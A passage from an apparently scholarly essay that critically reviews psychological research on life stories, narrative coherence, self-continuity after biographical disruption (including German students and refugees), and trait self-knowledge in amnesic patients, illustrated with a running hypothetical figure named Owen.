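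The two studies also differ on whether a story's subject matters. In Waters's data, coherence and purpose were more strongly linked in students whose stories dealt more with how the events had changed them. This suggested that coherence helps most when people are making sense of who they are. Vanden Poel and Hermans tested the idea by asking each person for one memory that was important to their identity and one that wasn't. Coherence was no more closely related to well-being for the first memory than for the second. They suggest that a general tendency to write about identity may matter more than the choice of memory, but they didn't test this.

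Coherence is also not very consistent across one person's stories. People's scores for one memory correlated at only .32 with their scores for the other. How well Owen tells the story of the bomb is therefore a weak guide to how well he would tell the story of his years in the warehouse.

Vanden Poel and Hermans note as another limit that, in the 2015 version of Waters's study, well-being was related to the coherence of stories about unique events but not of stories about recurring ones. Much of a role consists of recurring events. Owen is a nurse and a father mainly because of hundreds of ordinary shifts and breakfasts. Researchers who ask him about one extraordinary day may learn about the moment when he took on a role but miss most of what it is like to have it.

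These weak results concern single events, so they don't refute Baerger and McAdams, who scored whole life stories.

### Do coherent stories connect people's identities?

A story can score high for autobiographical reasoning without connecting any roles. For example, a teller can get a high score by explaining how a bad exam made her more careful at work, without mentioning any other role.

Yampolsky, Amiot and de la Sablonnière (2013), in *Multicultural identity integration and well-being*, addressed the question more directly by scoring how people related their cultural identities to each other. They interviewed 22 Canadians aged 18 to 26, most of whom had parents from two cultures or were the children of immigrants. Each told the story of growing up with their cultures, in chapters, with high and low points, and then answered questions about how the cultures fitted together.

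The researchers distinguished three patterns. Some people favoured one culture and pushed the others aside, like the Chinese-Canadian woman who considered herself "Canadian, not Asian". Others kept their cultures apart. A woman with Italian and Irish-British parents said she felt different from one setting to another, because "it was never both at the same time". A third group connected their cultures while still recognising the differences between them. A US-born man with a Lebanese parent and a French parent compared himself to a Swiss army knife. He said talking to a Lebanese person made him feel more Lebanese for the moment, but the rest of him didn't go away.

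Coders rated every statement of this kind from 1 to 7 for how fully it showed each pattern. They also rated the stories for coherence on a scale from Baerger and McAdams's study. On that scale, a coherent story sets the scene, follows events through to their consequences, expresses feeling and ties events to larger themes. People told more coherent stories the more they connected their cultures (a correlation of .53) and less coherent ones the more they kept them apart (−.66). Both correlations are far larger than those between coherence and well-being in the bigger studies.

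They are also less secure, because chance can easily inflate a correlation in a sample of only 22 people. Only three of them mainly kept their cultures apart. The participants were university-educated and came through the first author's distant contacts and their friends. The two ratings also overlap. Coders looked for the three patterns throughout the interview, including the story itself, and the coherence scale gives credit for reconciling inconsistencies. Someone who explained how her Chinese and Canadian sides fitted together could raise both scores with the same sentence. The overlap probably isn't the whole explanation, because connecting one's cultures also correlated with following events through (.47) and expressing feeling (.47), which don't require reconciling.

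Yampolsky and colleagues did not measure well-being separately, although their title mentions it. They treated coherence as the sign of well-being, partly because of Baerger and McAdams's results. Their study therefore can't show that people who connect their identities are happier, and Vanden Poel and Hermans's later result suggests that coherence is a poor substitute for asking people how happy they are.

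The most interesting result for McAdams's theory is about the people who favoured one culture. The researchers had expected their stories to be the least coherent, but the stories averaged 4.71 out of 7, against 5.10 for people who mainly connected their cultures and 2.92 for those who mainly kept them apart. The difference between 4.71 and 5.10 could easily be due to chance. All seven people who favoured one culture had chosen Canadian. The researchers suggest that this may have come easily to people who grew up in Canada, or that it helps to have chosen an identity freely. Whatever the reason, a story that leaves an identity out can be as coherent as one that fits it in. Owen could tell a coherent story that unites his roles as nurse and father but treats his time in the army as a few wasted years.

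Cultural identities are closer to the group identities in Stets and Serpe's scheme, such as belonging to a church, than to roles. Being a nurse involves particular duties to patients and colleagues, and Owen could resign. Being Lebanese has no such set of duties, and it can affect how someone behaves as a son, a friend and an employee at once. Two cultures may also have conflicting norms about how to live, whereas the roles of nurse and father more often conflict because both take time. People who connect their cultures in a story might therefore not do the same with their roles.

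The psychologist William Dunlop has studied roles more directly. With two colleagues, he examined in 2013 how much people's traits, goals and stories differ between contexts, and in 2014 how the professional and relational parts of the self appear in goals and stories. Comparing contexts is a sensible start, since a single life story may leave out a role that the teller finds dull. But measuring how much the stories differ would have the same problem as measuring trait overlap, because different stories can still be connected. Owen's work story might be entirely about agency and his family story entirely about communion, but the nights by the incubator would still explain why he became a nurse.

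In a direct test, researchers would ask each person for separate stories about work, family and love. Coders would mark each place where the teller used one role to explain another and note which roles never came up. The researchers could then check whether people who make more of these connections feel more unified, and whether that still holds after controlling for personality traits and writing ability. None of the well-being studies described above did this.

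### What else the scores may measure

Verbal ability is the most obvious rival explanation. An articulate person will find it easier to set a scene, keep events in order and explain what the events meant. Owen's less talkative colleague on the night shift might connect her roles just as well in her mind and still score lower. Waters's correlations did not control for verbal ability. Vanden Poel and Hermans found no difference in coherence between people with more and less education, but education is only a rough guide to how well somebody writes. Graci tested the explanation more directly in *Narrating the Stories of Our Lives Over Time and its Functional Implications*, and found that features of people's stories predicted their health at five points in time even after controlling for verbal ability and personality. Verbal ability therefore can't explain everything the scores predict, though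 it may still account for part of the differences in coherence.

Culture affects both the stories people tell and what a high score means. McAdams and McLean describe a study by Phillip Hammack, who found that young Israelis mostly told redemptive stories and young Palestinians mostly told stories of contamination and tragedy, in line with how each group tells its history. A coder looking for redemption would score the Israelis higher, but this wouldn't show that they had individually made better sense of their lives.

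Coherence may also not be linked to the same benefits everywhere. *The link between emerging adult's narrative identity in familial context*, a Turkish thesis, used interviews with 91 young adults about turning points involving their parents to examine how causal and thematic coherence related to qualities such as caring and confidence. Research with young Turkish adults has found that, among those who see themselves as highly autonomous, people whose stories had more causal coherence were less caring and less connected to others. Causal coherence may mean something different where people expect a life to be less individual.

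Coders also bring their own idea of a good story, or learn one from the manual. Yampolsky and colleagues give examples of stories their coders rated high and low. In the high-scoring one, a student reports some classmates for missing school, and they accuse her of favouring other Chinese students. She goes to her best friend, furious, and ends up asking herself who she is. It has a conflict, a confidante and a moment of self-discovery, like a scene in a novel. In the low-scoring one, a woman rambles from her Saturday Mandarin classes to riding bikes with a white boy from her class, who later gave Spice Girls bubble gum to every girl except her. He told her it was because she was mean, and she remembers being sad. A sympathetic reader might see a story about not belonging, and the woman may see it too, but she didn't spell it out for the interviewer, so the coders had little to give her credit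 for.

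## What happens to self-continuity after a life change

People may need a life story mainly after a biographical disruption, a large outward change such as a divorce, an emigration or the loss of a job. Most studies of stories and well-being could not have detected this because they didn't separate people whose lives had recently changed from people whose lives had stayed the same. Habermas and Köber (2015) did separate them in *Autobiographical Reasoning in Life Narratives Buffers the Effect of Biographical Disruptions*. They examined whether people who explain such changes when they tell their lives keep more of the sense of being the same person.

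They were interested in the feeling of being the same person over time, rather than the judgement that one is. Owen would never doubt that he is the nineteen-year-old in his army photograph, but he might find the young man strange, as if he were looking at somebody else's son. People seldom notice the feeling of continuity until it weakens like this.

Habermas and Köber describe three things that normally sustain self-continuity. People relive past experiences from the inside, as Owen does when he remembers the weight of his friend's body. They also tend to remember their past selves as more like their present selves than they were. And much of life stays the same, since most people wake up in the same body and house and go to the same job. A disruption removes much of that stability, and the difference between past and present can become too large for this bias in memory to offset. On their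 account, the person then has to work to maintain continuity through autobiographical reasoning, finding causes and lessons that link the old life to the new one.

Other psychologists doubt that the feeling needs so much support. Bluck and Liao (2013), in *I Was Therefore I Am*, propose two levels of self-continuity. The more basic one is a sense of existing through time that comes from remembering. Habermas and Köber take them to mean that a change of surroundings is unlikely to disturb this level. Stanley Klein goes further and treats the feeling as something people just have. Habermas and Köber reply that some people complain of feeling cut off from who they were, and that psychiatrists have long taken such complaints seriously.

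### The Frankfurt study

Habermas and Köber studied 150 people in six age groups, from about 17 to 69, most of them well educated. Each person wrote their seven most important memories on cards and put them in order. They then told their life story for about fifteen minutes, without interruption, to explain how they had become who they were. The researchers divided the transcripts into clauses and marked where the teller made one of eight kinds of argument about change.

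| Kind of argument | Example from the study, paraphrased |
|---|---|
| Developmental status | The teller was too young at the time to understand what was going on |
| Biographical background | Trouble with a physics teacher led the teller to study physics out of defiance |
| Formative experience | A burn-out made money matter less |
| Lesson learned | The next time the teller falls in love, schoolwork mustn't suffer |
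| Generalised insight | People probably always miss each other that much after a first kiss |
| Turning point | The arrival of a child turned the teller's life upside down |
| Event that changed the personality | A journey left the teller a little more confident |
| Event that revealed the personality | A visit to Vietnam showed how far the teller had drifted from Vietnamese culture |

A person's score was the percentage of clauses that contained an argument. The remark about the first kiss therefore counts as much as the one about the burn-out, although the burn-out explains far more about how somebody changed. Coders also agreed less on the last two kinds of argument than on the other six.

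After telling their life stories, people filled in two short scales. On the first, they reported how often in the past four years they had separated from a partner or found a new one, gained or lost friends, experienced serious illness or death among people close to them, moved house, moved town, or changed occupation. The second measured self-discontinuity, the reverse of self-continuity. People rated how far they agreed with four statements, including that photographs of themselves from four years ago looked a little unfamiliar and that at the core they were still the same person as then.

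People whose lives had changed more felt slightly more discontinuity with their past selves (a correlation of .26). Across the whole sample, people who reasoned more felt only very slightly less discontinuity (−.11), and this correlation could easily be due to chance. But Habermas and Köber had predicted that reasoning would matter only after a great deal of change, so they divided the sample into four equal groups by amount of change. In the table, a negative correlation means that people who reasoned more felt less discontinuity.

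| Change in the past four years | Reasoning and discontinuity | The same, with age held constant |
|---|---|---|
| Least | .03 | .04 |
| Second quarter | −.11 | −.08 |
| Third quarter | −.01 | .09 |
| Most | −.43 | −.36 |

In the quarter with the most change, reasoning accounted for 18.5 per cent of the differences in discontinuity, or about 13 per cent with age held constant. In the other three quarters it accounted for almost nothing.

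### Is the difference between the groups real?

A correlation can be significant in one group and not in another even when the difference between the two correlations isn't significant. Habermas and Köber don't report a test of that difference, but I calculate one below from their figures.

The quarter with the most change had 37 people, and the other three together had 113. The correlations in those three quarters average about −.03. Ronald Fisher's standard test converts each correlation *r* into a value *z′* = ½ ln[(1 + *r*)/(1 − *r*)], whose margin of error depends only on group size.

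- For the 37 people with the most change, *r* = −.43 gives *z′* = −.460.
- For the other 113, *r* = −.03 gives *z′* = −.030.
- The standard error of the difference is √[1/(37 − 3) + 1/(113 − 3)] = .196.
- The difference of .430, divided by .196, is 2.19.

If reasoning and discontinuity were equally related in both groups, a gap this large would turn up about three times in a hundred. With age held constant, that rises to slightly less than five times in a hundred. The difference is probably real, but another sample could easily fail to show it. Its size is also very uncertain, because with 37 people, a measured correlation of −.43 is compatible with a true one anywhere between about −.12 and −.66.

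The test also assumes that the top quarter is the right cutoff. Habermas and Köber had a reason to look at the people with the most change, but the theory doesn't specify whether they are the top quarter, third or tenth. An analysis using each person's exact amount of change would have avoided the need for a cutoff.

### Other explanations of the Frankfurt result

Of the 37 people with the most change, 32 belonged to the four youngest groups, whose average ages ran from 17 to 29. More than half of the people with the least change belonged to the oldest. There were too few people to repeat the analysis within each age group, and Habermas and Köber accept that their finding holds only for young adults, so someone of fifty whose marriage ends might cope differently. The measures also suit some ages better than others. One of the four statements about discontinuity asks people to think back ten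 years, when the youngest participants were about seven, and the scale of change includes house moves but not puberty.

The study measured reasoning and discontinuity on a single occasion, so the influence could run the other way. A woman who still feels close to her younger self may find it easier to explain what led from that self to her present one. Telling the story may also have restored a sense of continuity during the session, since everyone told their life story before rating their discontinuity. Habermas and Köber point out that this would strengthen the case for a causal effect, but that we then couldn't infer that people had been using their stories this way before they came to the laboratory.

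They also claim, too strongly, to have refuted John Locke, who thought memory was enough to make someone the same person over time. They did not measure how well or how vividly people remembered their pasts, and those who reasoned more may also have remembered more. They concede that vivid memories could make reasoning more effective, or even be necessary for it. And Locke was asking what makes someone the same person, which they could be without feeling that they are.

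The result fits McAdams's account of plot better than his account of imagoes. Habermas and Köber counted only arguments that explain change, not claims to have been the same person underneath all along. They therefore tested plot, but not whether an imago such as Owen's "one who stays" keeps a person continuous. They suspect that finding a common thread may help more once a disruption is further in the past.

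Nor did they check whether people connected their roles, so the study concerns continuity over time and says little about unity across roles.

### Refugees in Germany

Refugees may lose their home, work, language and family at once. In *Autobiographical Meaning Making Protects the Sense of Self-Continuity Past Forced Migration*, Camia and Zafar (2021) repeated much of the Frankfurt study with 31 refugees, all but one of them men. They had come to Germany from countries such as Eritrea, Afghanistan and Syria, and had been there for about a year and a half on average when they took part in the summer of 2015. Roughly half lived in a refugee camp, and most had no right to stay permanently.

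Each participant told their life story in English for about 25 minutes. Some found continuity in how they had grown. One, who couldn't cook an egg before fleeing, thought living alone had made them a better person. Another, who had always been strong, was disturbed at having to beg because "it's not like me". The coders counted both as connections between an event and the self.

In the whole group, reasoning was unrelated to discontinuity. Camia and Zafar then divided the refugees by how much had changed since their flight. Among the sixteen with less change, those who reasoned more tended to feel less discontinuity (Kendall's tau = −.36). Among the fifteen with more change, the correlation was weaker and positive (.15). Kendall's tau suits small samples and usually gives lower values than the measure used in Frankfurt.

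Their abstract presents this as a reversal, in which reasoning goes with more discontinuity when stress continues, but the numbers are too weak to support that. If there were no relation, fifteen people would produce a value as far from zero as .15 about four times in ten. Even the −.36 passed the significance threshold only because the researchers used a one-tailed test, which counts only results in the predicted direction. The safest reading is that reasoning may have helped the refugees whose lives had since settled somewhat, and that this study can't show whether it helped or harmed the rest.

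The abstract also links reasoning and related kinds of meaning making to more intrusive memories and hyperarousal among the refugees who had gone through the most further change. But in the paper's table, people in that group who made more connections between events and themselves tended to report fewer intrusive memories (−.41) and less hyperarousal (−.44), although neither figure is significant by the usual standard. General distress tended to be higher among those who gave a fuller account of how they had become who they were. Distress may have led them to search for an explanation, or the search may have turned into brooding, as Camia and Zafar suggest.

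Reasoning was associated with self-continuity among the Germans who had been through the most change, but among the refugees who had been through less. Every refugee, however, had already been through a greater upheaval than a change of flat or boyfriend. The findings are compatible if reasoning does little when nothing has happened, helps after a disruption that is mostly over, and stops helping while the disruption continues, because a refugee still waiting to learn whether he may stay can hardly explain how that episode of his life ended.

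Camia and Zafar reached this account after seeing their results. They had predicted that reasoning would help the refugees in general. Their measure of continuing stress is also poor. It is the Frankfurt scale of change with small adjustments, so it counts new friends and relationships along with bereavements, and leaves out the uncertainty about asylum. That uncertainty may also have shaped the stories. Many refugees refused to take part, some because they feared that telling their life stories would endanger their asylum claims.

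### Experiments on restoring continuity

To test whether remembering or storytelling makes people feel more continuous, researchers have to assign some people to do it and others to do a different task. Jiang, Chen and Sedikides (2020) did this in the last three of the seven online studies of American adults reported in *Self-Concept Clarity Lays the Foundation for Self-Continuity*. Participants did not have to be going through a life change. Instead, the researchers unsettled their self-concept clarity, which is how clear people's beliefs about themselves are and how well those beliefs fit together.

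Clarity is close to what Erikson meant by unity across roles, since the questionnaire measures whether a person's beliefs about themselves conflict. In the first study, with 212 people, clarity and self-continuity correlated at .32. In the second, 108 people described either two sides of their personality that conflicted or two that fitted together. Those who described a conflict then rated their continuity with the past at 5.50 on a nine-point scale, compared with 6.22 for the others. So unity across roles and continuity over time seem to be linked. A man who has just been thinking about how his roles as soldier and father conflict may also feel further from his past.

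In the sixth study, 182 people first described a conflict or a harmony in the same way. Then half listed at least five events from their own lives, and the other half listed general events, such as items in the news. The seventh study, with 155 people, replaced the list with three minutes of writing. People wrote either a life story about how major experiences had made them who they were or an explanation of why protecting the environment is important. The table shows their average self-continuity afterwards, on a seven-point scale.

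| Had just described | Wrote about their own past | Wrote about something else |
|---|---|---|
| Study 6 (list of events): two sides in conflict | 5.06 | 4.44 |
| Study 6 (list of events): two sides in harmony | 4.88 | 4.88 |
| Study 7 (short life story): two sides in conflict | 5.16 | 4.59 |
| Study 7 (short life story): two sides in harmony | 5.10 | 5.18 |

People who had described a conflict felt less continuous if they then wrote about the news or the environment, but not if they wrote about their own past. For people who had described a harmony, the topic they wrote about next made almost no difference. If writing about the past simply led people to give higher ratings to statements about it, both groups would have done so, which makes that explanation unlikely.

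The evidence is still fairly weak. The effect depends on a pattern across all four groups, and chance alone would produce a pattern at least as strong as the sixth study's about 4 times in 100, and the seventh's about 8 times in 100. Those studies used a writing task to change people's clarity. The fifth study measured people's usual clarity instead and found a similar pattern, which chance would produce about 2 times in 100. The agreement between the three studies is more persuasive than any single result. All of them measured continuity immediately afterwards, so the effect could have worn off within hours.

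The comparison between listing events and telling a life story matters most for narrative identity. After thinking about a conflict, people who listed events scored .62 of a point higher than those who wrote about something else, and people who told their life story scored .57 higher. Those who made lists were not asked for causes, lessons or turning points. If anything restored these people's continuity, remembering seems to have been enough, and a plot had no measurable further benefit. However, the life stories averaged only 72 words, which leaves little room for a plot.

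This result does not directly contradict the Frankfurt study, because Habermas and Köber allow that remembering may be enough while life is stable, and thinking about one's contradictions for a few minutes is a much smaller disturbance than emigrating. Together, the two results raise the possibility that memories repair small breaks in continuity but larger breaks need an explanation. Jiang and colleagues did not test this. Researchers would have to recruit people soon after a real disruption, ask some to list memories and others to explain how their lives had led to the present, and question them again months later.

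Some evidence suggests that people turn to their past without being prompted. In the third study, people who had described a conflict were somewhat keener to write about their own life events than people who had described a harmony, but no keener to write about events in society. The questionnaire study *Remember me* found that people with a less clear sense of who they were reported recalling their past more often to create continuity. Camia and Zafar cite an experiment in which nostalgia strengthened Syrian refugees' self-continuity, especially among the more resilient, but they also cite evidence that nostalgia lowers well-being when the break with the past is too great.

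### Agency and coherence during psychotherapy

Jonathan Adler's *Living into the story* (2012) tracked the personal narratives of 47 adults in psychotherapy. They wrote one narrative before treatment began and another after each session, for twelve assessment points in all, and completed a measure of mental health each time. Coders scored the nearly 600 narratives for agency, as a proxy for the purpose that a life story is supposed to provide, and for coherence, as a proxy for its unity.

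Agency, the sense in people's writing that they could influence their lives, rose over the course of therapy, but coherence did not. People whose agency increased more also improved more in mental health, and the increase in agency came first. The result held after Adler accounted for demographic differences, personality traits and ego development, a measure of the complexity of a person's view of themselves and the world.

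The order of events counts against the idea that people tell more agentic stories only because they already feel better, but it doesn't show that the stories cause recovery. A therapist's encouragement might affect a client's writing within a week and their mood within a month, in which case the story would be an early sign of recovery rather than a cause. Everybody in the study was in therapy, so Adler couldn't compare them with people who began to tell more agentic stories without therapy.

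Adler's outcome was also mental health, which can change independently of self-continuity. A woman who gives up drinking might be delighted to feel that she is no longer the person in last year's photographs, and some discontinuity could be part of her recovery.

Coherence also had little relation to continuity in studies that measured continuity directly. Camia and Zafar had each refugee's life story rated for temporal, causal-motivational and thematic coherence. In the whole group, all three correlations with discontinuity lay between −.01 and .03. Refugees whose lives had changed more since their flight also explained their development less coherently, so those with the most change to explain may have been the least able to explain it. Camia and Zafar cite a more favorable result from a Belgian study, in which coherent memories seemed to protect students from distress after academic failure,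 at least for a while, but this result too concerns distress rather than continuity.

Autobiographical reasoning differs from both agency and coherence, and what people conclude from it probably matters as well as how much of it they do. Someone who loses a job can decide that it showed how resourceful she is, or that nobody will ever want her. Camia and Zafar cite earlier studies in which positive connections between an event and the self went with a stronger sense of identity and less distress, while negative ones went with a weaker sense of identity and more distress. The Frankfurt score did not distinguish positive from negative connections, so some of the people who reasoned a great deal may have explained their changes thoroughly but drawn negative conclusions about themselves.

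A later German project aimed to follow these processes over time. It ran from 2019 to 2022, according to the German Research Foundation's web page *The subjective life story as a resource for well-being*. The researchers planned to add a fifth wave of interviews, sixteen years after the first, to a study of whole life stories that had started with four younger age groups and later added two older ones. They also planned to roughly double the sample by recruiting new people. They would date each life event and examine continuity and well-being before and after it. They could then test whether people who already told coherent stories were better at explaining a later disruption, which would help with the question of cause that the Frankfurt study left open. They also wanted to know whether reasoning protects people from misremembering what they used to be like. The page gives no findings.

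### Changing roles in front of other people

When Owen applied to train as a nurse, somebody presumably asked him why a former soldier with a warehouse job wanted to. People who change roles usually have to explain the change to others while they are working it out for themselves. *Identity as Narrative* (Ibarra and Barbulescu, 2010) models how people do this when they change jobs or professions. Ibarra and Barbulescu drew the model's propositions from earlier research and did not test them, so the model is most useful for its predictions.

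They expect people to tell more stories about themselves during a change of role than at other times, especially when the change is large, departs from the usual career path or looks like a step down. A banker who becomes a candle-maker, an example from the linguist Charlotte Linde, has more to explain than a proofreader who becomes a copy editor. Linde describes how the banker could present her two jobs as one career by saying that she likes the same things about both, or that the skills she learned at the bank are useful in the shop.

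On this account, a good story should leave the teller feeling authentic, which includes feeling continuous with who they were, and should persuade other people to accept them in the new role. A story can do one without the other. Ibarra and Barbulescu quote an investment banker who wanted to move into international development and had to spend the first hour of every interview convincing charities that the idea wasn't insane. People in that position may have to tell a confident story about a move they have private doubts about, which can leave them feeling false.

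Ibarra and Barbulescu treat agency and a structured plot as the two main sources of coherence. They reason that a main character who acts deliberately can connect events that otherwise have little in common. Adler scored agency and coherence separately and found that only agency rose. His result therefore can't show that coherence in Ibarra and Barbulescu's broader sense stays flat, because that sense includes agency.

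They also predict that an agentic story can backfire. It should work well when other people admire the new role, and less well when the change is unwelcome. Factory workers who lose their jobs may do better to blame the employer or global markets than to present redundancy as their own decision. If this is right, Adler's finding may not carry over from therapy to people who had little say in what happened to them, such as most refugees, who may find a story about controlling their own fate absurd.

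Listeners also shape these stories. Newcomers to Codependents Anonymous, a self-help group for people in unhealthy relationships, learn to look for the origin of their troubles in childhood, and members steer them there if they begin with something recent. Technical workers who leave permanent jobs to become contractors tend to tell the same story, in which an expert grows tired of office politics, something threatens his job, and he escapes. So the autobiographical argument that connects someone's old role to the new one may come from people who already hold the new role. This fits the sociologists' view that nobody has a role identity until others place them in the position. If so, the argument is also weaker evidence of what caused the change.

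Ibarra and Barbulescu suggest that people keep the stories that feel true and that others accept, and revise or drop the rest. Over time, a successful newcomer should end up with consistent stories about who they have become, while someone whose stories still conflict will take longer to settle. New acquaintances are easier to convince because they have no earlier version to compare with the new one. Owen's army friends might have remembered that he once talked of becoming a mechanic. The nursing school heard only about the bomb and the incubator, and he may have kept telling his story that way partly because it got him in.

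## People who have lost autobiographical memory

Suppose Owen survived a cardiac arrest but could no longer recall the bomb, the warehouse or the nights by the incubator. If his life story is what unifies him, losing those memories should make him less recognisably himself and leave less to connect his roles as nurse and father. A few people have lost this much memory, and psychologists have tested whether they still know what their own personalities are like.

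### Episodes, facts and traits

Episodic memory is memory of particular events as one experienced them. Semantic memory holds facts, including facts about oneself, but not the occasions on which one learned them. Owen uses episodic memory when he feels his friend's wound under his hands again, and semantic memory when he writes on a form that he left the army at twenty-seven. A person can lose episodic memory and keep semantic memory. Rathbone (2009) mentions a woman who knew that burglars had broken into her house twice but could recall no details of either break-in.

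How people know their own traits is less obvious. If someone asks Owen whether he is patient, he might work it out from times when he was patient, or he might consult a summary of himself stored in memory. To find out which people do, the psychologists Stanley Klein and Judith Loftus asked healthy people whether a trait word described them, then asked them to recall a time when they had shown that trait. If answering the first question had brought such times to mind, it should have made them quicker to answer the second. It didn't, which suggested that they had consulted a summary.

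Critics could object that the test might have missed memories that came to mind only faintly. The psychologist Sakaki argued in 2007 that the conclusion rested on questionable assumptions. A reply, *The functional independence of trait self-knowledge*, accused her of misreading the position and of using procedures that its defenders had warned against. Studying people with amnesia avoids this dispute, because a person who can't recall any relevant occasions can't be relying on conscious memories of them.

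### Knowing what one is like without remembering

W.J., an eighteen-year-old student, fell and hit her head in the first week of her second term at college. Five days later she could not recall any event from the previous six or seven months, which covered her whole time there. Klein, Loftus and Kihlstrom (1996), in *Self-Knowledge of an Amnesic Patient*, read her 24 cue words and asked her to match each with a memory from the past six months. She produced none, while three other students found memories for 96 per cent of the cues.

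The researchers also gave W.J. a list of 80 trait words and asked how well each had described her since she came to college, from "not at all" to "definitely". They asked again four weeks later, when her memory had returned. Her two sets of answers correlated at .74, compared with .78 for two women with no memory loss.

W.J. could have been consistently wrong about herself, so the researchers also asked her boyfriend of three and a half years to rate her. His ratings correlated with hers at .65, the same figure as for the two comparison couples. She also accepted 19 unflattering words, including "boring" and "undependable", and rejected some flattering ones, such as "sociable" and "polite", so she wasn't simply flattering herself.

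But W.J. still remembered parts of high school, and might have assumed that she hadn't changed much since then. Rathbone raises this possibility, which Klein and colleagues had tried to rule out by asking W.J., during her amnesia, to rate herself at high school too. Her later description of her college self matched those ratings less well (.53) than it matched her first description of her college self (.74). So she seems to have known something about the person she had become at college, though the difference was significant only on a one-tailed test. The researchers also concede that the trait words might have brought back memories that the cue words had missed.

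K.C. (Kent Cochrane) suffered widespread brain damage in a motorcycle accident and could not recollect anything he had ever done, so the high-school objection does not apply to him. In a study published in 1993, which Klein and colleagues summarise, Endel Tulving asked him on two occasions to judge which trait words described him. His two sets of answers matched 78 per cent of the time, and he agreed with his mother's judgements of him 73 per cent of the time. But most people will say they are kind and deny that they are cruel, so K.C.'s answers would have partly matched a mother's description of almost any son, and we need to know how closely.

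D.B. was a 78-year-old man whose heart stopped while he was playing basketball. Klein, Rozendal and Cosmides (2002, *A Social–Cognitive Neuroscience Analysis of the Self*) tested him about two months later. He could not recall a single experience from any part of his life. He responded to only six of 24 cue words, and his family judged those six answers to be jumbled fragments of his remote past. He then rated himself twice, a week apart, on 60 trait words. His daughter also rated him, and two healthy people of similar age did the same tests with their own grown-up children. The table gives the correlations.

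| Ratings compared | D.B. | Healthy parents |
|---|---|---|
| The parent's self-ratings, a week apart | .69 | .74 |
| The parent's self-ratings and their child's ratings of them | .64 | .62 |
| D.B.'s self-ratings and the other children's ratings of their own parents | .30 | |
| The parent's ratings of their child and the child's self-ratings | .23 | .61 |

D.B. would have agreed with his daughter at roughly the .30 level if he had only described a generally decent parent. He agreed with her more than twice as closely, so he must have known something about himself in particular. The other memory tests distressed him so much that the researchers sometimes had to stop, but he seemed to enjoy this one. He volunteered remarks about himself, for instance that he always tried to be considerate, but he never described a time when he had been.

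These results are good evidence that people can know their own traits without recalling the events that revealed them. They are weaker evidence about whether a person's character survives amnesia, because the studies measured what patients believed about themselves, not how they behaved. D.B. and his daughter may both have described the man he was before his heart attack. She had known him for decades before it and for only two months after it.

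K.C.'s character did apparently change. Rosenbaum and Moscovitch report that family and friends described him in his youth as carefree, boisterous and a ringleader in mischief. At a neurological examination in 1986, several years after the accident, he was cooperative but markedly apathetic and indifferent. This change doesn't show that character depends on a life story, because his injuries extended well beyond the parts of the brain that support memory and could have caused his apathy directly.

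### How much of the story was gone

A life story can include facts that the teller knows but cannot relive. During her amnesia, W.J. still knew which classes she had taken and the names of her teachers and college friends. *The case of K.C.* (2005) reports that K.C. also kept much of his general knowledge, including knowledge about himself. If Owen had amnesia like theirs, he might still be able to say that he became a nurse because of what he saw when his daughter was born early. He would know this the way he knows why his grandfather emigrated. An autobiographical argument links one fact to another, and a person can make that link without reliving either.

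W.J. and K.C. may therefore have lost the particular events of their life stories but kept much of the overall outline. The trait tests can't settle this, since a person can judge whether adjectives describe them without telling a story.

D.B. had lost more of his life story. Asked 36 questions about the facts of his life, such as addresses, jobs and friends' names, he answered 42 per cent correctly, compared with 92 per cent for the healthy comparison group. He knew where he was born and which high school he had attended, but not the year of his birth or the name of any childhood friend. He probably could not have explained in detail how he had become who he was, yet he still knew what he was like. His case is the most direct evidence here against the view that self-knowledge needs a life story, but it is a single case with a comparison group of only two people.

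Klein and colleagues suspect that knowledge of one's traits is independent of both episodic and semantic memory, but they accept that it could belong to a specialised part of semantic memory that D.B.'s injury spared. D.B. may also have judged himself partly by how he felt and reacted at the time, which might not require remembering past events.

People with psychogenic amnesia typically do lose their sense of personal identity along with their memories, as Rathbone notes, and doctors typically find no brain injury or disease that explains the memory loss. Occasionally the amnesia begins with a fugue, in which someone turns up wandering and doesn't know who they are. The contrast with K.C. and D.B. suggests that losing episodic memories isn't enough to cause this loss of identity. Patients with psychogenic amnesia can also lose basic facts about themselves, and whatever caused the amnesia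 may have disturbed their identity separately.

### Continuity without a remembered past

Being able to describe oneself correctly is different from feeling that one has been the same person all along. Bluck and Alea (2008), in *Remembering Being Me*, point out that a newt stays the same newt all its life with very little memory, and presumably without reflecting on it. An amnesic person could likewise have a stable character but feel little connection with the person they were.

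Klein and colleagues treat the feeling of continuity through time as one of six parts of the self. The other five are memories of episodes, knowledge of one's traits, knowledge of the facts of one's life, the sense of causing and owning one's thoughts and actions, and the ability to reflect on one's own thoughts. D.B. retained his trait knowledge and the last two. They write that severe amnesia can disrupt the feeling of continuity, and cite another of their papers, about D.B., as an example. So D.B. may not have felt continuous in the ordinary way, even though he could describe his own character as well as a healthy person could.

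This would fit Klein's claim elsewhere that episodic memory lets people relive their experiences as their own, and Habermas and Köber's view that reliving the past helps to sustain self-continuity. K.C. could neither recall his past nor imagine his future, and a life story in McAdams's sense requires both.

There is less evidence about self-continuity than about traits, and it is mixed. Klein and colleagues write that H.M., who could not form lasting new memories after brain surgery in 1953, kept "a continuity of identity" through forty years of ageing, but they give no measurement of it. Unlike K.C. and D.B., H.M. kept many memories from before his operation, so he may have continued to feel like the young man he remembered. It would help to ask amnesic patients the questions about self-continuity that the Frankfurt participants and the refugees answered.

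In *The multiplicity of self*, Klein and Gangi conclude from such cases that the self is not a single, unified entity. The cases show that injury can damage one part of the self and spare another. But parts that can fail separately may still work together in a healthy person, as Klein and his colleagues assume, and McAdams's claim is about what makes them work together.

### Craver's defence of amnesic persons

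The philosopher Carl Craver, who worked with K.C., argued in *A Preliminary Case for Amnesic Selves* (2012) that losing episodic memory does not by itself take away the abilities that make someone a self or a moral agent. He was opposing writers who treat people like K.C. as less than full selves on the grounds that they are trapped in the present. Anyone who disagrees, he argued, has to check those abilities one at a time.

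K.C. could apparently still take his own future into account, though he couldn't imagine himself in it. Donna Kwan, Craver and their colleagues offered him choices between smaller sums of money straight away and larger sums after a delay. If caring about the future required being able to picture it, he would be expected to take the smaller sums. He discounted the delayed sums, as everyone does, but no more steeply than some healthy people do.

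Craver's argument succeeds against the claim that K.C. was not really a person. Strawson would presumably welcome it, since he too denies that a person needs a story. The argument does less to settle whether a life story unites a person's roles, because K.C. could be a full moral agent, with preferences and a future he took into account, and still be unable to say how his life before the accident related to his life after it. McAdams claimed only that people who can't answer that question lack one kind of unity, not that they stop being persons.

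### Alzheimer's disease

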